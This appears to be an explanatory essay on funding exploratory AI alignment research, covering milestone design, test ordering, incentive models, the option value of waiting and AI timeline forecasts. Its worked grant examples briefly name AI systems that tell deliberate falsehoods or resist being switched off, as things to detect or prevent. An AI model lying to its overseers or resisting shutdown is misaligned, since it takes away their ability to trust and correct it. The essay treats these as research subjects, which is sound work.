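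Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because experimental results depend partly on chance. *TasteVal* (2026), which also tests predictions of AI experiments, ran 24 experiments nine times each, changing only the random starting point, and the scores still varied.

Forecasts in the natural sciences are less accurate, but the experts there were better at judging which outcomes they could predict. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models correctly predicted 14% to 26% of experimental outcomes, and human specialists about 20%. The specialists were right 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable and 5% of the time on those they considered unpredictable. The models' judgments of predictability were much less reliable.

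A funder could use that skill before making a seed grant by asking specialists to predict the result of the proposed experiment and say how predictable it is. If they all confidently expect the same result, the funder will probably learn little from the experiment. If they disagree, or say that nobody could know, the experiment is more likely to produce new information.

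## Which milestones should decide whether an exploratory grant continues?

A good milestone is a result that would change the funding decision, arrives before the funder must commit the money, and is hard to produce if the direction is unpromising. Hiring a researcher, releasing code and submitting a paper are poor milestones because a team can do all three whether or not its idea works.

Before the grant starts, the funder can write down what it will do if the team gets a particular result and what it will do if the team doesn't. If the two answers are the same, the result wouldn't change the funder's decision, so no gate should depend on it, though it may still be worth reporting.

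The timing of a milestone depends on practical details such as staff contracts and approval times. If the researchers' contracts end after 12 months and the funder takes two months to approve a follow-on programme, the evidence has to arrive by month 10. If it arrives in month 12, the funder must either decide without it or pay the team to wait, and the best people may already have found other jobs.

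A milestone can also be too hard. If almost no team could reach it in a year, the result gives the funder little basis for deciding whether to continue the grant.

### The Heilmeier questions

The questions that DARPA's managers answer to win approval for a programme are a useful starting point for choosing milestones. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight, which George Heilmeier developed and brought to the agency as its director in the 1970s:

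1. What are the researchers trying to do, in words without jargon?
2. How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
3. What is new in the approach, and why should it succeed?
4. Who would benefit from success, and how much would it change?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What is the budget?
7. How much time does the work need?
8. Which "exams", halfway through and at the end, will show whether the project has succeeded?

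Only the last question is about milestones, but the others help answer it. The funder can use the answer about current practice to identify the existing method the new one has to beat. The answer about risks can help the funder decide what to test first, and the answers about cost and duration can be used to work out how much evidence is needed and by when.

None of the eight questions covers how easily a project could pass its exams if its main idea were wrong. This matters in alignment research, where sparse autoencoders with largely random parts scored almost as well as ordinary ones on a standard measure. A funder could add a ninth question about the best result the team could get if its idea were false. If that result is close to the proposed milestone, the team should choose a harder milestone.

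### Which test should come first?

Many projects work only if several uncertain things are all true. Effort spent on the easiest part first is wasted if a later part turns out to be impossible. *Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) recommends starting with whatever gives the most information per unit of time. Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, made little progress for over a year before he adopted this approach, then completed a project every four months on average. He says other changes helped too, so his experience is only weak evidence for the method.

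For independent tests that a project must all pass, there is an exact rule. Suppose test 1 costs c₁ and the project passes it with probability p₁, while test 2 costs c₂ and has a pass probability of p₂. The funder stops at the first failure. If test 1 comes first, the expected cost is c₁ + p₁c₂, because the funder pays for test 2 only after a pass. The other order costs c₂ + p₂c₁. Test 1 should therefore come first when

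c₁ + p₁c₂ < c₂ + p₂c₁,

which rearranges to

c₁/(1 − p₁) < c₂/(1 − p₂).

The funder should run the tests in ascending order of cost divided by the probability of failure. For example, if test A costs $20,000 and has a 50% pass rate, while test B costs $60,000 and has a 90% pass rate, test A should run first because its ratio is $40,000 and test B's is $600,000.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
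| Cost | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Chance of failure | 50% | 10% |
| Cost ÷ chance of failure | $40,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected total cost if this test comes first | $50,000 | $78,000 |

Running A first saves $28,000 on average. The project has a 45% chance of passing both tests in either order, so the saving comes entirely from learning about failures sooner.

The same rule works for any number of tests. If two neighbouring tests are in the wrong order, swapping them lowers their combined expected cost and doesn't affect any other test, because the project still has the same chance of reaching the tests that follow. Repeating these swaps puts the whole list in order. There is therefore no need to compare every possible order, although Steinhardt writes that one would have to when there are many tasks.

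The cheapest test does not always come first. Suppose test C costs $5,000 but the project has a 95% chance of passing it. Its ratio is $100,000, so it belongs between A and B. The expected cost is $51,000 in the order A, C, B, compared with $52,500 if C comes first.

The rule assumes that a team learns the result only when it finishes a test. Steinhardt also considers tasks that can fail at any moment, with a constant hazard rate. In his example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard task takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. The easy task should come first if failure shows only at the end, but the hard task should come first if failure can show at any time, because its hazard rate is about 0.23 an hour, compared with 0.21 for the easy task. Nobody could estimate the chances of success in research precisely enough to rely on so small a difference,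 so the rule is most useful when the ratios are far apart, as they are for A and B.

Even when one step has to come before another, a team can often test a simplified version of the later step first. Before building a large data set, it can examine a few thousand examples by hand. It can also measure the ceiling on a system's performance by replacing an unfinished component with a stand-in that, for example, looks up the correct answers. If the whole system still performs badly, improving that component will not fix it.

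Failing such a test is more informative than most research failures. Steinhardt warns that an experiment may try only 0.1% of the ways to carry out an idea, so its failure is weak evidence about the rest. He therefore looks for the reason an attempt failed and asks whether other versions would fail for the same reason. A funder can do the same at a gate, since an argument that covers every version of an idea is a much stronger reason to abandon a direction than one failed attempt.

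### Does the threat of stopping discourage bold research?

A gate also affects what researchers choose to work on. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) models a worker who can try a new method, use a conventional one or avoid work. The employer sees whether the worker succeeds but not which method they used. The new method is less likely than the conventional one to succeed at first, but becomes the better choice if it does.

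In an invented example, a conventional method has a 50% chance of success each year. A new method has a 40% chance in its first year and, if it succeeds, an 80% chance in its second. A researcher who tries the new method, and returns to the conventional method if it fails in the first year, can expect 1.02 successes over two years (0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5). A researcher who never tries it can expect 1.00, so trying it is slightly better.

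Now suppose the funder ends the grant after a first-year failure. The new method then yields 0.72 successes on average and the conventional one 0.75. A researcher who wants as many successes as possible will now choose the conventional method, and the funder may never find out that its rule caused the change.

Manso finds that the cheapest contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing extra for early success, because the conventional method produces early successes more often. The contract rewards later success, including success after an early failure. If the new method is risky enough, the contract may even reward early failure, because failure is then better evidence that the worker tried something new.

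A funder may still have reason to stop some grants. The threat of termination discourages idleness as well as exploration, and Manso finds that its overall effect depends on whether researchers are more tempted by idleness or by safe topics. Researchers who turned down better-paid work for a speculative project are probably more tempted by safe topics, but a funder with many applicants it doesn't know may reasonably worry about both.

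Manso's other results are easier to apply. Committing to a long-term contract encourages exploration, which a series of short contracts may fail to do however much they pay. Workers also need timely feedback, because they can't switch back to the old method if they don't know the new one has failed. A funder can therefore review projects often and still tolerate failure, if a bad review changes what researchers do next without immediately ending their pay.

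Bank of America tried to make failure acceptable by setting a target failure rate of 30% for a team that tested new services. In the team's first year, only 10% of its experiments failed. According to Manso, the team's leader feared that the bank would not accept the team if it failed too often. Researchers will judge whether a funder accepts failure by what happens to the people who fail, whatever the funder tells them.

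### Evidence from biology

The best-known evidence from research funding is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), the study behind the earlier comparison of Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) scientists with others. HHMI tolerates early failure, while the comparison group's NIH grants had shorter review cycles and less forgiving renewals.

HHMI chooses outstanding scientists, so simply comparing them with NIH-funded scientists would have been misleading. The study gave more weight to NIH-funded scientists who resembled those HHMI appoints, and compared how each group's output changed over time. HHMI's scientists produced more high-impact papers. They also moved towards new topics, as Manso's theory predicts.

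HHMI's selectors may have seen promise that earlier publications didn't show. HHMI also gives longer funding and greater freedom than the NIH, so the study can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of tolerating failure. It also provides little evidence about one-year grants to people without a track record. The study is a good reason to be careful about ending grants early, but it only weakly supports removing gates.

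Manso and Florian Ederer isolated the incentives better in a laboratory experiment. They found that people explored more when their pay rewarded later success without penalizing early failure than under a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. The threat of termination could undermine exploration, and a payment on dismissal could reduce that harm. Participants ran a simulated business for a short time, so the size of the effect may be quite different in research.

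### How can tolerance and gates work together?

Tolerating early failure also affects which projects a funder will start. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, argue that investors who tolerate early failure choose less radical projects, because they give up the right to abandon them. In *Innovation Policies*, a later version of the paper, they conclude that only investors who don't tolerate failure can start the most radical projects. In the seed-grant example, for instance, a funder that had to pay for the follow-on programme whatever the signal would never make the seed grant, because it would lose $2.2 million on average.

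The conflict is smaller if the funder protects researchers rather than their ideas. In Manso's model, the worker who explores drops the new method after an early failure and works on something else. A funder can support the same switch by ending a line of research at a gate and continuing to pay the researchers while they write up what they learned and find their next project.

This protection can be cheap compared with a follow-on programme. In the earlier invented example, a $100,000 seed grant produces a good signal 21% of the time and may lead to a $2 million programme. Promising $40,000 in salaries to every team the funder stops would add about $32,000 to the average cost of a seed grant. If the direction has a 2% chance of being promising, a success would have to be worth $39.4 million for the funder to break even, up from $37.1 million. A funder that could afford the original grant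 could probably afford the promise too, and might receive bolder proposals.

### What if researchers know more than the funder?

Researchers usually see the evidence first, and may be the only people who understand it. They can exaggerate progress to keep their funding, or hide progress if reporting it would make their terms worse.

*Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) studies a project that needs two breakthroughs, the first of which only the researcher can see. The second completes the project and is visible to everyone. The researcher can secretly divert money for personal benefit. If the funder threatened to end the grant on a fixed date unless the researcher reported the first breakthrough, a researcher who hadn't made it would claim to have done so.

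Their solution is a soft deadline. The funder guarantees money until a certain date, then asks about progress. A researcher who reports the first of the project's two breakthroughs gets a fairly short, firm deadline to complete the project. One who doesn't goes on probation, during which the funder may end the project at random until the researcher reports progress. Researchers have little reason to claim a false breakthrough, since they would struggle to make both before the firm deadline. They also have little reason to hide a real one, since the project might end during probation.

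Green and Taylor know of no funder that explicitly uses random termination, and researchers would probably hate it. But a funder can adopt the more practical part of the scheme by following each claim of progress with a short deadline for something it can check. If a team says it has a working detector, for example, the funder could give the team six weeks to submit it for an outside test. Green and Taylor also find that the funder benefits when reporting is slightly burdensome, so some paperwork may be useful.

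Researchers can also misreport bad news. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) considers contractors who hide idleness by inventing setbacks or delaying reports of real ones. The paper again recommends a soft deadline, with a bonus for finishing early.

In Green and Taylor's model, the project is known to be good from the start, but a seed grant is partly meant to find out whether a direction is good. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) includes this uncertainty. In its model, a researcher works on a project of unknown quality and may privately obtain a finding that proves it is good. Success is public, and the funder can pay a bonus for it.

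In Li's main example, the project has a 75% chance of being good. Each period of work costs the researcher 1 unit and has a 50% chance of success if the project is good and 10% if it is bad. If the funder could see findings, it would offer a bonus of 3.68 for success in any of the first three periods, but only 2 after a finding, because a researcher who knows the project is good has a 50% chance of success, so a bonus of 2 just covers the cost of a period's work.

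When findings are private, this contract fails, because a researcher with good news can hide it and keep working for the higher bonus. Li shows that the funder can do no better than announce one bonus schedule in advance and ignore reports when setting pay. In the example, the bonuses are 3.57, 3.61 and 3.68 in the first three periods and 2 after that. By the fourth period, a researcher who has found nothing thinks the project has a 27% chance of being good. The expected bonus is worth about 0.42, less than the cost of working, so the researcher stops. A researcher who has a finding continues, so the funder can tell from the choice whether there is a finding.

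The result holds even with hard evidence, since a researcher who can't fake a laboratory record can still withhold it. Li points out that the NIH follows a similar pattern. It uses annual reports to decide whether a project continues, but generally sets each year's amount when it first makes the award. The NIH may have chosen its rules for other reasons.

Alignment funders can't copy Li's contract directly, because it depends on a success that both sides can recognise and a researcher who bears the cost of continuing. Most grants pay salaries whether or not the work succeeds, so a researcher who privately learns that the idea is bad still has a reason to continue. Paying salaries for a few months after a project stops makes it easier to admit that the idea is bad. Funders can also follow Li by fixing the size of later payments in advance, so a team doesn't lose money by reporting early that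 its work has become easier.

### How can a team reach a milestone without learning anything?

A team can pass a test by trying often enough. Suppose a team in the seed-grant example tries several versions of its method, each with an independent chance of passing, and reports only the best.

| Versions tried | Promising directions that pass | Others that pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
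| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 99% | 49% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 59% | 1.7 |

After four attempts, the ratio is below the 1.8 needed to justify the $5 million programme. This can happen even when the team is honest, since trying variations is a normal part of research. The remedy is to let the team experiment freely on one set of data, then have someone else run the chosen version once on a second set.

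A team can also make a milestone easier to meet by choosing an easy problem, comparing its method with a weak rival, or persuading the funder to lower the target. ARPA-E's teams may have lowered their targets this way when they changed their milestones. The funder can't foresee every such change, but it can record the original target and the reason for each revision. Someone other than the programme officer should decide whether meeting the revised milestone would still justify the follow-on programme.

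A team may miss its target but discover why no version of the method could reach it. The discovery ends that line of research, but it should count in the researchers' favour when they next apply for funding.

### Milestones for an interpretability grant

Suppose a team has $100,000 and a year to develop a method that uses a language model's activations to detect deliberate falsehoods. A follow-on programme would cost $2 million. All the figures here are invented.

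| Date | Result sought | Stop if | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | The method separates falsehoods from honest answers when the team lets it train on the test examples | It fails even with this help | The team, which shares its code and data |
| Month 5 | On three kinds of falsehood absent from its training data, it catches at least 10 percentage points more than a linear probe, at the same false-alarm rate | It succeeds on fewer than two kinds | An outside researcher, who keeps the test data secret and runs the test once |
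| Month 9 | It keeps at least half of that advantage on a larger model from another company | It keeps less than half | The same outside researcher. The funder decides by month 10 |

Passing the month 2 test shows very little, but a method that fails it has little chance of passing the harder tests. The month 5 test is much harder for a bad idea to pass, because simple methods such as linear probes often work well. The month 9 test checks whether the result depends on one particular model.

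Suppose the three stages cost $15,000, $35,000 and $50,000, and a team that reaches each stage has a 70%, 40% and 50% chance, respectively, of passing it. The tests are in the right order because the ratio of cost to chance of failure rises from $50,000 to about $58,000 and then $100,000. The team would spend $53,500 on average instead of $100,000, and 14% of such projects would pass all three stages. The saving is useful, but far smaller than the cost of one mistaken follow-on programme. If money is short, the funder should cut the team's own experiments before the outside test.

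### Milestones for a theoretical grant

A theoretical project has no benchmark, so the funder has to rely more on named people. Suppose an 18-month grant funds a search for mathematical conditions under which an AI system would have no reason to stop people from switching it off.

| Date | Result sought | Stop if | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | A definition that gives the right answer in five simple cases, which the judges chose before seeing it | It gets a case wrong and the team can repair it only by adding a special exception | Two outside researchers, one of whom doubts the approach |
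| Month 9 | A theorem or a counterexample for systems with a fixed goal | The team has neither and can't state precisely what is blocking it | A mathematician checks the proof, and the two researchers judge whether it matters |
| Month 15 | An extension to systems that learn their goals from data, or a proof that none exists | The result depends on assuming that the system has already learned the right goal | The same three people. The funder decides by month 16 |

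A counterexample in month 9 would meet the milestone but might still end that line of research. The funder should say so at the start, or the team will have a reason to look only for theorems.

Checking a proof is easier than judging whether its assumptions fit real AI systems. A judge who shares the team's outlook may accept those assumptions too readily, and a determined sceptic may reject any result. Before the work begins, the funder can ask the sceptic what result would change their mind. If the sceptic can't name one, the funder needs a different judge. If the team thinks it can't produce that result within 18 months, the funder should either allow more time or value the grant only for its own results.

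## When is it worth waiting before funding a research direction?

Gates and milestones help only after a funder has started paying. Before that, the funder has an option to defer, which lets it decide next year whether to start. The value of waiting is what the funder gains by learning more before it makes a commitment it can't undo.

Suppose a $5 million programme will turn out to be worth either $12 million or $2 million, with equal probability, and the funder will learn which next year at no cost. (All figures about funders in this section are invented.) Funding the programme now is worth 0.5 × $12 million + 0.5 × $2 million − $5 million, or $2 million. Waiting is worth 0.5 × ($12 million − $5 million), or $3.5 million, because the funder will pay only if the programme is worth $12 million. The funder should therefore wait, even though funding the programme now would be better than never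 funding it.

Waiting is less attractive if the opportunity might disappear in the meantime. If the chance of that is x, waiting is worth (1 − x) × $3.5 million, which is less than $2 million once x exceeds about 43%. If the opportunity is sure to survive but late results are less useful, waiting is still better unless the delay lowers the programme's worth by more than a quarter. Bernanke's general rule, in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), is to commit only when deferring would cost more than the information is expected to be worth.

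The $1.5 million gain from waiting comes entirely from the bad outcome, in which the funder avoids paying $5 million for something worth $2 million. If the good outcome were worth $100 million, waiting would still gain $1.5 million, but the funder would lose far more if the opportunity disappeared. A 3.2% chance of that would be enough to make immediate funding the better choice.

A very large payoff is therefore a reason to fund a programme sooner, but only if the programme is already worth funding, and most speculative ones aren't. In the seed-grant example, the funder would decline to commit today anyway, so it loses nothing by looking again next year, and it gains only if the evidence is better by then.

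### Choices that are hard to undo

The idea that delay can have value came from environmental economics. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) gives the example of a canal through Everglades National Park. A government that delays can still build the canal later, but it can't restore the ecology once the canal is built. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year showed that this asymmetry gives delay an extra value when the decision-maker expects to learn more. Arrow and Fisher called this extra value quasi-option value.

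For a programme of uncertain worth V and cost K, with no cost of delay, quasi-option value is

E[max(V − K, 0)] − max(E[V] − K, 0),

where E means the expected value. The first term is what waiting is worth if the funder learns V before deciding, and the second is what it is worth if the funder learns nothing. In the two-period example they are $3.5 million and $2 million. The difference is never negative, because a funder can always ignore the news and do what it would have done without it.

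Waiting isn't always right, even when the quasi-option value is positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* partly to clear up this confusion. Suppose the programme would also produce $2 million of results this year that the funder can't get by starting later. Funding now is then worth $4 million and waiting $3.5 million, so the funder should start, although the quasi-option value is still $1.5 million.

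Fisher and Hanemann also warn against treating quasi-option value as a separate benefit. Quasi-option value corrects an analysis that replaced uncertain results with their average. A decision tree that includes next year's choice already accounts for it, so a funder that adds "option value" to the value calculated from the tree counts it twice.

In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) argues that quasi-option value is formally the same as the value of postponing an investment in business economics. The two are equal in the original example, at $1.5 million. But with the extra $2 million of early results, the funder wouldn't postpone, so the right to postpone adds nothing, while the quasi-option value is still $1.5 million. Fisher also says that postponement has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting, which is easier to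 defend.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives an example in which waiting is worthwhile even though the firm loses a year's sales. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now has an NPV of $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an NPV of $386. The firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642 or, at the original cost, if the chance of a price rise is above 88%.

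Money spent on research is also hard to recover, but a funder seldom has to spend it all at once, and an early chance to stop removes much of the reason to wait. Suppose the $5 million programme costs $1 million in its first year, and the funder can stop when the news arrives. Starting now is then worth 0.5 × $7 million − 0.5 × $1 million, or $3 million. Waiting is still worth $3.5 million, but a 14% chance of losing the opportunity is enough to justify starting now, instead of 43%.

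### How far above its cost should a programme's value be?

News often arrives gradually, and a funder that has waited a year could wait another. McDonald and Siegel worked out when to invest if the investor can wait indefinitely. Dixit and Pindyck made this timing problem part of a general theory of investment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

Let V be what the programme would be worth if it started today, and I its cost. The investor plans to start when V first reaches some higher level, C. This will gain C − I, but only after a delay of unknown length, and the expected discount for that delay works out as (V/C)^β, where β is a number greater than 1. The plan is therefore worth

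(C − I) × (V/C)^β.

A higher C increases the gain but makes the investor wait longer for it. The product is largest when C equals

V* = I × β/(β − 1),

so the investor should start as soon as V reaches V*. In Pindyck's notation,

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

Here r is the annual interest rate and σ is the volatility of V, the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. The payout rate, δ, is the share of V that the investor gives up each year by waiting. For an apartment building this is the rent, and for a research programme it might be the good done by getting results a year earlier.

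With r and δ at 4% and σ at 20%, σ² is also 0.04, so β is ½ + √2.25, or 2, and V* is twice the cost. The funder should therefore start a $5 million programme only once it is worth $10 million. If it is worth only $5 million today, its NPV is zero, but the right to start it later is worth ($10 million − $5 million) × (5/10)², or $1.25 million. The published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986), likewise concludes that waiting until benefits are twice the cost can be right for reasonable parameter values.

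The next table shows how the threshold changes, as a multiple of the cost, with the interest rate kept at 4%.

| Payout rate, δ | Volatility 10% | Volatility 20% | Volatility 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.42 | 2.00 | 2.76 |
| 8% | 1.11 | 1.39 | 1.78 |
| 20% | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.27 |

The threshold of twice the cost applies only under particular assumptions. If a year's delay reduces the programme's value by a fifth, the ordinary NPV rule is nearly right. A chance of losing the opportunity altogether also lowers the threshold. McDonald and Siegel show that a constant hazard rate has the same effect as raising the discount rate by that amount. In the example where the threshold is twice the cost, a 10% yearly hazard lowers it to 1.46 times.

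In this rule, σ measures how much V will move while the funder waits, and a research funder can easily misuse the rule by treating σ as a measure of how unsure they are. The estimated value of an untested idea changes only when somebody produces evidence, so σ is zero if nobody will. If r equals δ, the threshold then falls to the cost, and waiting has no value however uncertain the idea is.

Private risk is a problem for this rule too. Pindyck notes that if no traded asset tracks V, the investor can still use the formula with a discount rate in place of the interest rate, but no theory gives the right discount rate. According to Çetinkaya and Thiele, Henderson found in 2004 that an imperfect hedge lowers both the value of the option and the threshold, so the investor should start sooner. A precise multiple for a research grant would be hard to defend on this basis.

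### Who will produce the evidence?

Now suppose that the only way to find out whether the programme is worth $12 million or $2 million is to do some of the research. A funder that waits a year still faces the same even chance, and may have lost the team. Fisher and Hanemann call this "dependent learning", as opposed to "independent learning", in which the information arrives whether or not the project goes ahead. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough to sell.

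They point out that the decision then depends on how much work it takes to get the information. The next table applies this to the two-period example.

| How the funder learns the programme's worth | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Free, from outside, within a year | Wait | $3.5m |
| From a separate $0.2m seed grant | Make the seed grant, then decide | $3.3m |
| After spending the first $2.5m of the programme | Start, and stop if the news is bad | $2.25m |
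| Only when the programme ends | Fund it now | $2m |

If waiting alone would teach the funder nothing, a seed grant provides most of the value of waiting, because it lets the funder start learning while postponing the large commitment. Technical uncertainty favours an early start in Pindyck's model of uncertain costs for the same reason.

Companies seem to combine delay with research in a similar way. Imperial College London summarises a study of about 550 manufacturers in which market uncertainty led firms to postpone product launches and spend more on R&D. The extra caution benefited some firms but remained risky for others.

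A funder has more reason to wait if others will do the research anyway and publish what they find. Suppose another group may reveal the answer within the year, and the funder must decide about the programme at the end of that year. Making its own seed grant is worth $3.3 million. Relying on the other group is worth $2 million plus $1.5 million times the chance that the group succeeds, so it is better only if that chance is above 87%. The funder saves just $0.2 million by leaving the work to someone else. If several funders each expect another to pay for the first test, nobody may run it.

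Before waiting, the funder should ask who is working on the question and when they expect results. If a dozen groups are already active, they will probably produce evidence without another seed grant. If the only person who wants to try the direction is an unfunded researcher, waiting for more evidence usually amounts to a refusal, because nobody is producing any.

General technical progress can also be a reason to wait, as with ARIA's cancelled award. Even predictable progress can justify a delay. If $3 million of the programme's $5 million cost is for computing, and computing becomes 30% cheaper over the year, the same programme will cost $4.1 million. The funder should wait if the delay costs it less than the $0.9 million saved.

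Waiting for cheaper computing rarely reveals whether an idea is right. A funder can often use a seed grant to pay for a small test now and postpone the part that needs the most computing. The grant should focus on the uncertainty that outside progress won't resolve.

### What a research field loses by waiting

A research opportunity may disappear while a funder waits. Refusing to fund a project can be harder to reverse than funding it, because the refusal may break up the only team able to do the work. The standard examples treat delay as the choice that keeps both possibilities open, as it does for an undeveloped forest that will still be there next year.

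Pindyck observes that investment in new workers is partly irreversible, since hiring, training and firing are expensive. This is a reason to hesitate before recruiting a team and before letting an existing one go. Suppose the team in the two-period example has a 50% chance of dispersing for good if it gets no money this year. Waiting is then worth $1.75 million, less than funding the programme now. If the funder can keep the team together for $0.3 million, waiting is worth $3.2 million. Such a grant can be worth making even if the research it funds produces no useful information, because it preserves the option to fund the programme when the outside evidence arrives.

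Because skills take time to build, a short delay can lose a larger share of the work than of the time available. Suppose a researcher needs three years of training, and the results will be useful only within the next ten years. Ten people who start now can do 70 years of skilled work between them. If they start two years later, they can do 50, so using up a fifth of the time loses 29% of the work. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about building up a field, where delay reduces the years of work people can do before it is too late to matter. Delay can also rule out an action that nobody can take later in a similar form.

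Waiting can also delay later research that depends on the programme. If three projects need a data set that the programme would create, postponing the programme holds up all three. If each delayed project costs $0.5 million, the total is $1.5 million, which cancels the whole gain from waiting in the two-period example. A funder that values each grant separately will miss this cost because it falls on projects that nobody has proposed yet.

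## How do short AI timelines change the value of waiting?

Alignment research has a deadline, the arrival of advanced AI, but nobody knows when it will come. It may come before even a seed grant has finished. This weakens the case for waiting, and it can also weaken the case for a slow seed grant. AI that arrives early may do some of the research itself.

### When might the deadline fall?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, revises its forecasts every few months. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both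 forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is a METR report estimating that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

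In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) expects slower progress but gives no date of his own. He argues that the METR report is evidence about the automation of AI research, and that AI might still struggle to master fields where data are hard to collect. He also doubts that AI explains most of the acceleration, since Anthropic has probably bought much more computing power for experiments. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their own work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI researchers' answers to a similar question imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

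In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Tadepalli's objections seem strong enough that 2027 shouldn't be treated as settled, but the recent record gives no reason to assume that forecasts tend to predict progress too early. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated it most. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

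The forecasts also change quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's even-odds date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little. The November revision moved Kokotajlo's date for a superhuman AI researcher by a year or more. A funder planning three years of research can expect the forecast to change within the first year.

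A funder of research meant to prevent a loss of control needs results before what Mowshowitz calls the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. None of the milestones above marks that point exactly. It could come soon after the first superhuman AI researcher, or years later if governments or companies slow down, as Lifland and colleagues urge them to.

### Losing the chance to start

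The simplest way to include a deadline is to suppose that the option to start may vanish at any moment, with a hazard rate of h. If the interest rate r and the payout rate are equal, the earlier formula for β becomes

β = ½ + √[¼ + 2(r + h)/σ²].

With r at 4% and volatility at 20%, as before, a hazard rate of 20% a year raises β from 2 to 4 (½ + √12.25). This lowers the threshold for starting from 2 times the programme's cost to 1.33 times.

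This calculation assumes that the danger ends once the programme starts. That is reasonable when the danger is that a team will take other jobs unless somebody hires it, but the arrival of advanced AI can make a half-finished programme worthless just as easily as one that never began.

Suppose the programme takes two years and the same 20% hazard continues throughout. The chance of finishing in time is e^(−0.4), or 67%. The programme's expected worth must still reach 1.33 times its cost, so its worth if completed in time must reach 1.33 ÷ 0.67, or 1.99 times its cost, which is almost the same threshold as without a deadline. The hazard increases the expected loss from waiting, but it also reduces the programme's expected worth, and here the two effects nearly cancel.

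### Failing to finish in time

The seed-grant example left out deadlines. In it, a $0.2 million grant gives a good signal 26% of the time, including the 8% of cases in which the direction is promising and the $5 million programme is worth $30 million. (These figures and the others about grants in this section are invented.)

Now give the seed grant one year and the programme two. If advanced AI arrives in the first year, the funder keeps its $5 million. If it arrives during the programme, the money is gone and the result is worth nothing. In millions of dollars, the seed grant's value is

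e^(−h) × [0.08 × 30 × e^(−2h) − 0.26 × 5] − 0.2.

Without a deadline, the value is $0.9 million, as before. It falls to $0.40 million at a hazard rate of 10%, reaches zero near 22%, and is −$0.19 million at 30%. Above about 31%, the programme isn't worth starting even after a good signal, so the funder loses the full cost of the seed grant.

The next table shows what happens if the funder shortens one of the stages without changing its cost or accuracy.

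| Hazard rate | Chance that AI has not arrived after three years | One-year seed grant, two-year programme | Six-month seed grant, two-year programme | One-year seed grant, one-year programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $0.90m | $0.90m | $0.90m |
| 10% | 74% | $0.40m | $0.43m | $0.59m |
| 20% | 55% | $0.05m | $0.08m | $0.34m |
| 30% | 41% | −$0.19m | −$0.19m | $0.15m |

Halving the length of the programme helps a great deal, because the $5 million is then at risk for one year instead of two, while halving the length of the seed grant barely helps. In this example, a funder worried about time should first ask whether the programme could be shorter, before trying to speed up the pilot study.

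Waiting has no benefit unless someone else is producing evidence. If the annual hazard of AI arriving is 10%, making the same seed grant a year later is worth $0.36 million today instead of $0.40 million, because AI may arrive before then. At a 30% hazard, the funder should decline the grant, and should still decline it next year if the hazard stays constant.

With a constant hazard rate of h, there is a 50% chance of arrival within 0.69/h years. The break-even rate of 22% therefore corresponds to about 3.2 years, or early 2030. According to Mowshowitz, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, which would leave the example close to break-even. The AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% chance before 2028 implies a hazard rate of roughly 38% to 92% a year until then. If beating top experts is the deadline, the seed grant is a waste of money on that forecast. Reasonable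 people disagree about timelines by enough to reverse the decision.

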